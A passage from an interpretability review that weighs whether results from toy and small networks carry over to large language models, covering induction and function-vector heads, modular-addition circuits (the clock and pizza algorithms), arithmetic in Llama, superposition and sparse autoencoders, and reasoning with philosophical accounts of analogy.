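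Feucht and colleagues found the concept-level heads by patching one head at a time and checking whether it raised the probability of a word's second token before the model had written the first. A head that does this is probably carrying the whole word.

In Llama-2-7B, ablating the token-level heads destroyed the model's ability to copy random tokens but left translation mostly intact. Ablating the concept-level heads made the model worse at translating and at producing synonyms and antonyms, but not at literal copying. The model could still copy lists of English words after either ablation, since each kind of head can do this alone. With 32 token-level heads ablated, models paraphrased text they should have copied. Llama-3-8B, for example, rewrote a Python loop in a more compact form. The results of ablating token-level heads were less clear in Pythia 6.9B.

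Concept-level heads and function-vector heads affect different parts of a translation. Feucht and colleagues patched concept-level heads from a prompt translating "child" from Spanish to Italian into one translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then produced the Chinese word for "child". Patching function-vector heads between translation prompts changed the output language but not the meaning.

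### Are induction heads a necessary stage?

Induction heads could still be necessary during training. In the Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads appear around step 1,000 of 143,000, while function-vector heads appear around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads start out as induction heads, and none of the heads they tracked changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggested that induction might help models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism.

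Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested this in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* by training a one-billion-parameter model in a way that gave little reward for induction. During training they ignored its errors on every token it could have predicted by copying what followed an earlier occurrence of the same pair of tokens. These tokens made up 31.7% of the text. The model was 66% less accurate at repeating random sequences than one trained normally. In a shorter control run, ignoring the same number of randomly chosen tokens hardly affected copying.

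The two models nevertheless did about equally well on 34 few-shot tasks that require more than copying. The altered model averaged 19.5% accuracy and the ordinary one 20.6%. In some of these tasks, an example in the prompt happens to have the right answer. With such examples excluded, the altered model did better, by 22.1% to 15.1%, and both models acquired the ability at similar times. Measured by falling loss, however, the altered model got worse during training.

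This kind of few-shot learning therefore doesn't seem to require many strong induction heads to form abruptly, at least at this model size. Şahin and colleagues saw similar trends in two further runs and in a model with 2.8 billion parameters. But some induction remained, and accuracy was low on many tasks, so a small amount of induction could still be necessary, or harder tasks could depend on it more.

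How researchers build a model also affects how much it relies on induction heads. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compared three models based on the same three-billion-parameter design and trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. The first was an ordinary 36-layer model. The second began with four layers and grew to 36 by duplicating layers during training. The third had 28 layers but used eight of them twice.

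In all three models, function-vector heads mattered more than induction heads for few-shot learning and less for the fall in loss, as Yin and Steinhardt had found. But ablating larger numbers of induction heads harmed the grown and looped models more than the ordinary one on both measures. Ten of the twelve strongest induction heads in the grown model descended from two heads in the original four layers. The importance of induction heads thus depends on more than the number of parameters.

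### How defenders can reply

In defence of Olsson and colleagues, their claim was about falling loss, and induction heads still matter more than function-vector heads on that measure. But this doesn't show that induction heads account for most of the effect. The measure, *L*₅₀ − *L*₅₀₀, also leaves out any contribution that is equally large at both positions. Kapl and colleagues found that ablating function-vector heads raises loss by a roughly constant amount beyond the early part of a text, and much of that increase cancels out in the subtraction. When they ablated 9% of heads in the ordinary model, function-vector heads mattered more than induction heads even for predicting late tokens.

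The case for induction heads is much stronger for tasks that depend on repeated patterns. In an experiment with artificial token sequences, *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) found that ablating all the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to guessing, and severely impaired one with three billion. Ablating the same number of other heads had little effect. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found strong induction heads in all eight small models it examined, but ablating the MLP block in the same layer as the top induction head harmed copying about as much as ablating the head itself, or more.

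Defenders can also say that ablating induction heads as a group underestimates their effect. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) found that some task-sensitive heads support the right answer and others suppress it. On one task in Pythia 410M, ablating the supporting heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer relative to the wrong one by 0.25, and ablating the suppressing heads raised it by 0.29. Ablating both groups together changed almost nothing. Induction heads may partly cancel out in the same way. In the ordinary model of Şahin and colleagues, two of the ten heads that attended most like induction heads suppressed the correct token. This is a reason to test smaller groups, but nobody has shown that cancellation accounts for Yin and Steinhardt's result.

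Another reply is that the original thesis covered more than literal copying. Olsson and colleagues included "fuzzy" induction, in which a head finds something similar earlier in the text and continues in a similar way. Concept-level heads fit this description well, and Feucht and colleagues mention research that treats function-vector heads as a form of induction over abstract variables. But Feucht and colleagues found little overlap between the strongest token-level and concept-level heads, so the heads that perform fuzzy induction are mostly not the ones that copy random tokens. Calling them all induction heads makes the thesis easier to defend but less informative, because many ways of using examples would then count as induction.

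### Presence and share

Hesse required an argument by analogy to rest on a causal connection within the source, which here is the small models. The ablations by Olsson and colleagues established such a connection between induction heads and falling loss, but not between induction heads and few-shot learning. Anyone who used induction heads to explain few-shot learning in large models was therefore relying on a connection that nobody had shown in small ones.

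Her condition about essential differences affects the claim that induction heads account for most of in-context learning. Induction needs at least two ordinary attention layers and training text that contains repetition. Large models have both, so Bartha's test makes it plausible that they also contain induction heads, and they do. How much of in-context learning these heads account for also depends on what else the model contains. Olsson and colleagues argued that a two-layer model without MLP blocks has no real alternative to induction heads. This lack of alternatives is a critical factor in the claim about their share, and a large model, which has MLP blocks and many more heads, may well have alternatives. The increase in size therefore does not weaken the inference that large models contain induction heads, but it may be a critical difference for the inference that these heads still account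 for most of in-context learning.

The same caution applies to Yin and Steinhardt's trend. The largest model they compared has seven billion parameters, so concluding that induction heads hardly matter for few-shot learning in a trillion-parameter model would again be arguing from smaller models to a larger one.

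## Does modular addition in toy networks show how language models add?

Olsson and colleagues argued from small language models to large ones. Other researchers start from toy networks trained on a single artificial task. The best understood of these networks adds numbers modulo 113, which means that totals wrap around to 0 at 113. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained this network and worked out its algorithm in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*.

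### Addition on circles

The network is a one-layer transformer with four attention heads, 512 MLP neurons and roughly 230,000 parameters. Nanda and colleagues trained it for 40,000 passes on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible questions. It soon answered all the training questions correctly but did badly on the others, so it had apparently memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes, its accuracy on unseen questions rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call such a delayed jump grokking.

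The trained network adds *a* and *b* in three steps:

1. It places each number *n* on several circles, at the point (cos *wn*, sin *wn*), where *w* = 2π*k*/113. The whole number *k* is the circle's frequency, or how many times the numbers 0 to 112 wind around it.
2. On each circle, it finds the point for *a* + *b* using the identities cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb* and sin *w*(*a* + *b*) = sin *wa* cos *wb* + cos *wa* sin *wb*.
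3. For each possible answer *c*, it turns this point back by *c* and checks how close it comes to the starting point, 0.

The logit for *c* is then approximately

Σ *α*ₖ cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113),

where *α*ₖ is the weight of each circle and the sum runs over the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

If *a* is 50 and *b* is 70, their sum is 120, which is 7 modulo 113. For *c* = 7, (*a* + *b* − *c*) equals 113, so every term is the cosine of a whole number of turns, which is 1. The table compares *c* = 7 with two wrong answers, weighting all five circles equally.

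| *c* | *k* = 14 | *k* = 35 | *k* = 41 | *k* = 42 | *k* = 52 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 8 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 15 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

The network needs several circles because a wrong answer can score very highly on one of them, as 15 does at frequency 14. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that with a single circle, the right answer's neighbours would also score highly. At frequency 1, for example, 8 would score 0.998.

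The evidence for this account is unusually strong. The formula explains 95% of the variance in the network's logits, and replacing the logits with the formula's values lowered the network's loss on unseen questions. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others improved it slightly. Nanda and colleagues also found that grokking did not occur without regularisation, such as the weight decay that kept shrinking the network's weights during training.

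### Clocks and pizzas

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls this algorithm the clock and reports that similar networks often use a different one. The clock has to multiply a function of *a* by a function of *b*, and attention makes this possible. Zhong and colleagues trained a transformer to add modulo 59 with its attention fixed to give both numbers equal weight. This network averaged the two points on each circle. The midpoint's angle is half the sum of the two points' angles (or directly opposite that), and the MLP layer then doubles it. They named this the pizza algorithm because it works inside the circle.

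On each circle, the two algorithms give the answer *c* these scores:

clock: cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)

pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*).

The extra factor makes the pizza's score depend on how far apart *a* and *b* are. On an ordinary clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so a single pizza can't distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8. No two of the 59 numbers are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. The fixed-attention network was 32.8% accurate with only one circle left and 91.4% accurate with three. For each of these circles, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the outputs and the clock formula about 75%.

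The algorithm a network learned depended on its width and on how much Zhong and colleagues let its attention vary. Many networks learned neither algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, compared with between 6% and 12% of those with two, three or four layers. These figures aren't reliable estimates for ordinary transformers, because many of the networks had weakened attention and the definition of a circle was strict. Still, anyone who extended the trend to a 32-layer language model would have expected to find no circles.

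### Other groups and attempts at unification

Modular addition is an example of a group operation. Shuffling five cards is another, because two shuffles in a row are equivalent to a single shuffle. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) generalised the clock to other groups in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposing that networks represent each element as a matrix and multiply the matrices. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, so this method is the same as the clock.

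*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) repeated the experiment with the same set-up and found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, apart from one trivial case. Instead, neurons responded to sets of shuffles that share a feature, such as all those that move the first card to third place. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) then objected that this explanation was also incomplete, because many arrangements of weights would fit it, including some that give poor answers. So researchers disagreed about the mechanism even in tiny networks with the same design and training.

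Some differences between mechanisms depend on how researchers analyze them. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that networks that multiply modulo 113 seemed to use nearly every frequency, rather than a few, because researchers had ordered the numbers by size. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, and multiplying powers of 3 means adding their exponents (9 × 27 = 3² × 3³ = 3⁵). When researchers order the numbers by exponent instead, they find that the network uses a few frequencies and the same algorithm as for addition.

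McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks and pizzas are also two versions of one algorithm. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The modulus 113 is prime, so it has no such factors, but each frequency still narrows the answer to a group of likely candidates, and a few frequencies together identify it.

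This description predicts that the number of frequencies grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and McCracken and colleagues confirmed this in clocks, pizzas and simple MLP networks. But it doesn't specify whether a network multiplies or averages. Someone arguing from toy networks to a language model would have to decide whether to infer the clock, the pizza or only this more general algorithm.

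### How a language model's task differs

| | Toy network | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Totals | start again at 113 | keep growing |
| Numbers | always one token | often several tokens |
| Training | one task | text of every kind |
| Data | about 3,800 questions, seen 40,000 times | billions or trillions of tokens, mostly seen once or a few times |
| Weight decay | strong | usually much weaker |

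The difference in totals looks the most serious, because a circle is a natural way to represent numbers only if they wrap around. In decimal notation, however, the last digit does wrap around. The last digit of 36 + 59 depends only on 6 and 9, so finding it is addition modulo 10.

Splitting numbers into tokens brings back more wrap-around, but it also requires the model to carry between tokens, which the toy network never has to do. Llama 3's tokenizer gives every number from 0 to 999 its own token and splits longer ones. To add 123,600 and 200,500, the model must first write 324, which already includes the 1 carried from 600 + 500. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) therefore describes a language model's state at each digit with two hidden variables, one for the raw sum of the digits and one for the incoming carry. *Close enough?* (2026) describes an account in which mistakes in long sums are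 usually off by one because noise pushes the carry signal across a boundary.

### Heuristics or trigonometry?

Most studies of arithmetic in language models avoid carrying between tokens by choosing numbers that each fit in a single token. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) did this with GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. Its circuits for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in Llama 3 8B had an average faithfulness of 0.96. A few attention heads move the numbers to the last position, where MLP blocks in the second half of the model produce the answer. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of these blocks were enough to do this.

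Nikankin and colleagues then looked at when these neurons were active. One responded to subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, such as 226 − 68, and raised the logits of numbers in that range. Others responded to simple patterns such as an even first number. An automated test matched 91% of the neurons to at least one such rule. Removing the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the questions to which it applied by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and lowered it less on other questions. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a proper algorithm or a memorised list of sums. They considered it unclear whether findings about modular addition in toy networks extend to larger language models.

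Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied two of the same models and Llama 3.1 8B, and concluded that all three use the clock. They tested sums of two numbers below 100, on which GPT-J was 80.5% accurate, Pythia 6.9B 77.2% and Llama 98.0%. They found that a model's representation of a number *a* is close to a fixed linear function of nine values:

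*a*, and cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

The periodic terms form circles and the first term stretches them along a line, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the shape a helix. To test whether GPT-J uses it, they patched only the fitted helix for *a* into a run with a different first number. This raised the right answer's logit by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they patched in the model's full activation. Attention heads carry the helices for *a* and *b* to the last token, MLP blocks 14 to 18 build a helix for *a* + *b*, and later blocks turn it into an answer.

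This is good evidence that the input numbers and their total lie on helices. The clock explanation is about how the model gets from the inputs to the total, and Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the trigonometric identities in the model. A model that looked up memorised sums and stored the results on a helix would pass the same tests. They also found that the helix for the total mattered less in Llama than in the other two models.

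Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that Anthropic released in 2024, seems to add numbers along two paths. When researchers traced how it adds 36 and 59, they found that one path estimates the total as near 92 and the other works out the last digit exactly. In the second path, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that combination, which works like an entry in a memorised table and leads to "ends in 5". Together, the two paths give 95. The same entry is active in some academic citations, where the model predicts the year of publication by adding a journal's volume number to the year before its first volume. When the researchers replaced the entry for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

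*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) sorts earlier work into a camp that finds algorithms and a camp that finds heuristics. The two camps' findings conflict less than their conclusions do. If a neuron responds to even totals, one camp would call it part of a circle with a period of 2, and the other would call it a heuristic. Either way, removing it should make the model less accurate on problems with even totals, so Nikankin and colleagues' ablations don't rule out the clock algorithm. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) reports that in Llama models with one to eight billion parameters, neurons mostly keep the same heuristics when a problem appears in symbols, words or code. But it classifies neurons by the same rules as Nikankin and colleagues, so its results can't show which account is right.

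Neurons that respond to a single range, such as 150 to 180, are harder to fit into the clock because their activity doesn't repeat. Kantamneni and Tegmark would probably not have noticed the difference between these neurons and periodic ones, because their totals never exceeded 198. Within that range, a neuron with a period of 100 could be active in only one or two places and look like a range detector. Nikankin and colleagues used numbers up to 1,000. A perfect clock should also be equally accurate for all pairs of numbers, but all three of Kantamneni and Tegmark's models were less accurate with larger numbers.

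### Six months after August

The clearest prediction from the toy network is for questions that wrap around, such as what month comes six months after August. Language models represent the months on a circle, so a model could answer by moving along it, as the toy network does. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, tested this in Llama 3.1 8B and found that layer 18 instead adds 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers, and later layers convert 14 into February.

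To show this, they took the part of the model's activation that carries the answer to a question about months and patched it into an ordinary addition problem. In over 60% of cases the model then gave the total that the month question would produce, or that total plus 100, and it never named a month. Totals of 9 and 21 both lead to September, but the model gave different numbers for them. A mechanism that added modulo 12 would have represented both totals the same way. Patching in the other direction also worked. For example, the activation from 6 + 8 made the model answer "February".

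The model sometimes got the total right but the month wrong. For questions it answered incorrectly, such as twenty months after October, patching recovered the correct total (here 30) in 63% of cases. Surprisingly, the model couldn't do explicit arithmetic modulo 7, 12 or 24.

The model does use circles in the addition itself, but they have periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, even for months, weekdays and hours. Feucht and colleagues traced them to 28 MLP neurons, about 0.2% of those in layer 18. Setting these neurons to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the layer's other neurons to zero reduced it only to 86%.

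These neurons also help to explain why both camps found evidence for their views. Each neuron belongs to a group with one period, and the group's outputs add up to an arrow that points to the total's place on a circle with that period. For 18 + 4, the group with a period of 5 points to 2, the remainder when 22 is divided by 5. Individually, the neurons look like heuristics. For example, one multiplies a signal that is active when the starting hour is a multiple of 5 by another that is active when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) similarly warns that the phrase "the addition circuit" conceals several interacting mechanisms.

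The clock's second step also needs a product of one signal from each number. But only about 17 of the 28 neurons keep the two numbers separate in this way, and only on the questions about months, weekdays and hours. In ordinary addition, both signals in every neuron respond to both numbers. Feucht and colleagues therefore narrowed the dispute by showing that the neurons in this model work together on circles, but it is still open whether the neurons follow the clock's identities, a variant of the pizza or a memorised table for each period. They also caution that the mechanism may not extend to other models.

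### Where the circles come from

Finding circles in both a toy network and a language model is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it seems. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, looked for repeating patterns in how models represent the numbers from 0 to 999. Periods of 2, 5 and 10 stood out in every trained model they examined, including older systems that only assign a vector to each word. The same periods stood out even in a count of how often each number occurs in text, presumably because people write round numbers more often.

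Fu and colleagues therefore used a stricter test, checking whether a simple classifier could read a number's last digit from its vector. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, a transformer with 300 million parameters scored 85. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored close to 0 after training on the same text, even though its pattern with a period of 10 was stronger. Larger transformers passed the test easily, so the similarity between toy networks and language models is more than a by-product of how often numbers occur. Kantamneni and Tegmark's patching and Feucht and colleagues' ablations also support this by showing that models use the periodic patterns.

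However, the causes of the circles seem to differ. Fu and colleagues trained transformers only on addition. When the numbers had up to nine digits, and so were split into several tokens, the models learned to separate them by their remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. Each token of the answer is then a sum modulo 1,000, so the task wraps around much as the toy task does. When every number and total was a single token, nothing wrapped around, and the models scored no better than chance on the classifier test. For models that learn only from addition, wrap-around is a critical difference in Bartha's sense.

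Language models have circles for single-token numbers anyway, because ordinary text provides another cause. When Fu and colleagues swapped numbers between passages, breaking the link between numbers and the words around them, the transformer's score fell from 85 to 29. They compare the similarity to that between the eyes of vertebrates and cephalopods, which evolved separately. In Hesse's terms, the horizontal similarity is real, but different vertical relations produced it in the toy networks and in the language models.

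This also explains why the periods differ. In addition modulo 113, no frequency has an advantage over another. Doubling every number modulo 113 preserves all the sums but changes every frequency, so it is an accident of training that the network uses frequency 14 rather than 15. Decimal notation, by contrast, favours certain periods. When Fu and colleagues trained models on addition in base 15, they found that the models instead separated numbers by their remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15.

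### A prediction or a hypothesis?

| Feature of the toy network | Language models |
|---|---|
| It represents numbers on several circles | Carried over to transformers with up to 671 billion parameters |
| Its frequencies are arbitrary | Did not carry over, since decimal notation favours 2, 5 and 10 |
| It adds by rotating around the circles | Disputed |
| It uses a circle that matches the cycle in the question | False for months, weekdays and hours in Llama 3.1 8B |
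| It generalises suddenly, after memorising | No sign of this so far |

The evidence on sudden generalisation comes from two studies. In Pythia 6.9B, Nikankin and colleagues saw the heuristics build up gradually from step 23,000 of 143,000, and Fu and colleagues saw the periodic patterns strengthen smoothly throughout training. But Pythia could already do arithmetic fairly well at step 23,000, so its ability may have improved suddenly before then.

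Nanda and colleagues used their network to study grokking and did not claim that language models add in the same way. Their result made that hypothesis plausible enough to test but gave little reason to think it probable, because the toy networks supported several rival algorithms and the deeper networks mostly had no circles. The hypothesis was still useful because it led Kantamneni and Tegmark to look for circles and gave Feucht and colleagues a definite alternative to test. Both used the kind of Fourier analysis that had worked on the toy network.

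To make predictions, researchers would need to know when a network forms a circle with a given period. One possible rule is that it does so when its training requires remainders for that period. The experiments with different number bases mostly fit this rule, except that models trained on base 16 scored no better than chance. Llama's treatment of months suggests the rule also needs qualifying, because a model that can already add may reuse that ability instead of learning a separate one for each cycle. Researchers could test this by following one language model through training. If models do reuse addition this way, the model might count months around a circle of 12 early on, then switch to ordinary addition once it can add.

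## Do toy models of superposition describe language models?

The toy model of superposition doesn't process text, and *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) describes it as a setting designed to encourage superposition. In Hesse's terms, its analogy with a language model is almost entirely formal. A network trained on modular addition has more in common with language models, since both do a kind of arithmetic.

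Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Only two directions in a plane can be at right angles to each other, so a third feature has to overlap with at least one of the others. When one of two overlapping features is active, anything that reads the other picks up a false signal, called interference. Researchers had already suggested that superposition is why many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) set out to show unambiguously that superposition can happen.

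### Two features in one dimension

Their model turns a list of features *x* into a shorter list *h* = *Wx* and reads it back with the same weights:

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*).

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and *b* is a list of adjustable constants. Training minimises the squared difference between *x* and *x*′, giving more weight to more important features.

The smallest case has two features and one dimension. If the weights are 1 and −1 and *b* is zero, then *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, and the outputs are ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) and ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁). Suppose each feature is active (equal to 1) 5% of the time, independently of the other, and 0 otherwise.

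| *x*₁, *x*₂ | *h* | Output | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 90.25% |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 4.75% |
| 0, 1 | −1 | 0, 1 | 4.75% |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0.25% |

The model recovers either feature when it is active alone, which happens for 9.5% of inputs. When both are active, once in 400 inputs, they cancel out and the model misses both, for a squared error of 2. The average error is therefore 0.005. A model that stored only the first feature and output zero for the second would have an average error of 0.05, ten times as much. In general, if each feature is active with probability *p*, the average error is 2*p*² when the model stores both features and *p* when it stores only one, so storing both is better whenever *p* is below one half.

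*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this research, works through the same case and shows that it depends on the ReLU. The best linear readout of *h* leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained, however rare the features are. The total error over both features equals the error from storing one feature perfectly and always guessing the average for the other, so a linear readout gains nothing from sharing.

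In larger versions, features can share dimensions in more ways. Elhage and colleagues trained models to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the models kept only the two most important ones. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, they stored four, in two opposite pairs. At 90%, they stored all five as the points of a pentagon. Neighbouring points of a pentagon overlap by 0.31, which a ReLU alone does not remove. Setting each constant in *b* to −0.31 would remove it, but would also lower the output for a fully active feature from 1 to 0.69.

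### Which assumptions does the result need?

Anyone can check the vertical relation in the toy model by hand, which is not true of the IOI circuit. The only uncertainty is whether language models meet the conditions under which the relation holds.

| Assumption in the toy model | Is it needed? | In language models |
|---|---|---|
| Features outnumber dimensions | yes | true of output tokens, unknown for other features |
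| Each feature is rarely active | yes | true of most tokens, plausible for other features |
| A nonlinear step follows storage | yes, in the smallest case | true of MLP blocks |
| Features are independent | no, if they seldom occur together | false |
| Training rewards recovering the features | in part | false, since models learn to predict the next token |
| Training data are unlimited | unclear | roughly true of models that see most text only once or a few times |

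The last assumption comes from *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023), which notes that the 2022 experiments covered only models trained on unlimited data.

Features in text are not independent. French words, for example, tend to occur together. If two features are active together with probability *q*, the loss from sharing is 2*q*, which is still lower than the loss from dropping one as long as the second feature is active in fewer than half the cases where the first is. Many pairs of features in text must meet this condition, and a network could learn to pair features that rarely occur together, such as French prose and Python code.

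The objective is a more serious difference. Training favors keeping a feature in a language model only if it helps to predict some later token, and the model must also compute new features from the ones it stores. Recent work on small networks suggests that the objective can determine whether they compute in superposition. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Braun and colleagues in which a network with 50 neurons had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. It did better than a network that handled 50 of them perfectly and ignored the others, which looked like computation in superposition. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) traced the advantage to a quirk of the set-up that mixed the features in the target. The advantage disappeared without the mixing.

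Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then trained a similar network without the mixing. With squared error, it again handled half of the features and ignored the rest. When they raised the errors to the fourth power instead, which penalizes large errors more, the network spread each feature over five to seven neurons and shared each neuron among 10 to 12 features. The loss is therefore a critical factor in Bartha's sense, at least for computation. Language models use neither of these losses, so the result gives no direct prediction for them.

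### Counting what a model knows

Elhage and colleagues give an informal reason to expect superposition in language models. These models store information about people with only a modest public presence, including some of the paper's authors, who probably account for fewer than one in a million tokens. GPT-2 small's residual stream has only 768 dimensions, and even much larger models have far fewer dimensions than there are people, places and phrases to represent.

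However, a model can tell apart more things than it has features. Four shapes and four colours make 16 kinds of object, but eight features are enough to identify them all. A model might likewise represent an obscure physicist by combining a profession, a nationality and a few other features, none of which is unique to that person. So the argument makes superposition plausible but doesn't establish it.

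Polysemantic neurons are also weaker evidence of superposition than they seem, because polysemanticity can have other causes. If two features each align with a separate neuron and both features are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, though the features still don't overlap. Shi and colleagues also describe models that had enough neurons for every feature, but in which some neurons became polysemantic because of their random starting weights. They report that nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes in a trained language model.

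### Sparse autoencoders

If features are in superposition, researchers can't find them by examining neurons one at a time. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to find the overlapping directions. It reverses the toy model's compression by turning an activation *h* into a much longer list *z*, most of which is zero, and then rebuilding *h* from it:

*z* = ReLU(*Uh* + *b*), and *h*′ = *Dz* + *c*.

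Each entry of *z* is a latent, and the corresponding column of *D* is the direction it represents. Training minimises the error in *h*′ plus a penalty on the size of *z*, which pushes the autoencoder to reconstruct each activation from few latents.

The early results were encouraging. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to a one-layer transformer. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues credit this and similar early work with finding interpretable features such as DNA sequences and legal terms. In 2024 Templeton and colleagues scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's main commercial models. Their largest autoencoder had 34 million latents, of which about 12 million were ever active. In the latest version of their paper, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), they write that the toy models triggered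 this line of research.

Twelve million latents don't show that Claude 3 Sonnet has 12 million features. Researchers choose the number of latents before training, and several latents may describe one feature. "Gemma Scope", which introduced a large set of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, makes this point about its 30 million latents.

### Loss and width

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, took a quantitative prediction from the toy model. When it represents nearly all features with some overlap, the squared overlap between two directions is about 1/*m*, where *m* is the number of dimensions, and the loss falls at the same rate. They compared this with language models from four families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, by fitting

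loss = *C*/*m*ᵃ + a constant.

The toy model predicts that *a* is 1, and the fit gave 0.91 ± 0.04. At the fitted value, doubling the width would leave 53% of the first term, compared with the predicted 50%.

This is some evidence for the analogy because the toy model could have predicted a different *a*. When it stores only the most frequent features, without overlap, *a* depends on how unequal the feature frequencies are. If they were as unequal as token frequencies in text, *a* would be close to zero, which the data clearly rule out.

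The result is less conclusive about superposition inside the model. Liu and colleagues treated tokens as the features and examined only the output layer, which holds one vector for each token. GPT-2 small has about 50,000 of these vectors in 768 dimensions, so they have to overlap regardless of what happens in the other layers. Randomly chosen directions in *m* dimensions also have an average squared overlap of 1/*m*. Wider models are usually deeper too, so Liu and colleagues had to assume that the loss due to depth shrinks at a similar rate. They mention that a theory that doesn't involve superposition also predicts a loss proportional to 1/*m*, though they think it applies mainly to models with more parameters than their data require.

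Their experiments also add weight decay to the earlier list of conditions. By changing it alone, they could move the toy model from storing a few features separately to storing nearly all of them with overlap. Language models seem to be in the second state even though developers usually train them with weight decay, and Liu and colleagues don't know why.

### Autoencoders on random networks

The theory of superposition inspired sparse autoencoders, but their success doesn't confirm the theory. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that such methods can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition. *Case Study*, an online assessment of the evidence, considers the theory validated in toy models but little more than a proposal for real ones.

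In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of the same models with random weights. A language model then described when each latent was active, and they scored each description by how well it predicted the latent's activity. In many settings the scores for trained and random networks were similar. Bricken and colleagues had made the same kind of comparison on their one-layer transformer and found that the scores did differ. Heap and colleagues also saw a gap in the smallest Pythia models, but it narrowed as the models grew. Anyone who assumed that the scores would distinguish trained from random networks in large models because they had done so in a small one would have been misled.

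Random networks may score well because they preserve superposition that is already in their input. If an activation is a sum of a few feature directions, *h* = *Dz*, multiplying it by any matrix *M* gives *Mh* = (*MD*)*z*, a sum of the same few features along new directions. Even a random network gives each of its 50,000 or so tokens a fixed vector, so it starts with more token identities than dimensions. These fixed vectors seem to matter, because even in a trained model the scores fell almost to chance when Heap and colleagues replaced them with fresh noise at every occurrence of a token. If this explanation is right, the autoencoders find real superposition in random networks, but training didn't produce it, whereas the toy model is about superposition that training produces.

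The scores did not reflect one difference between the trained and random networks. In later layers, latents in the trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in the random networks mostly responded to one or a few.

Korznikov and colleagues left the language model intact but fixed some of the autoencoder's weights at random values, or kept its directions close to random ones, and trained the rest. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting named concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts stored in the model.

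The features an autoencoder learns also depend on its random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 latents on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed, and found that the autoencoders shared just 30% of their features.

### How defenders can reply

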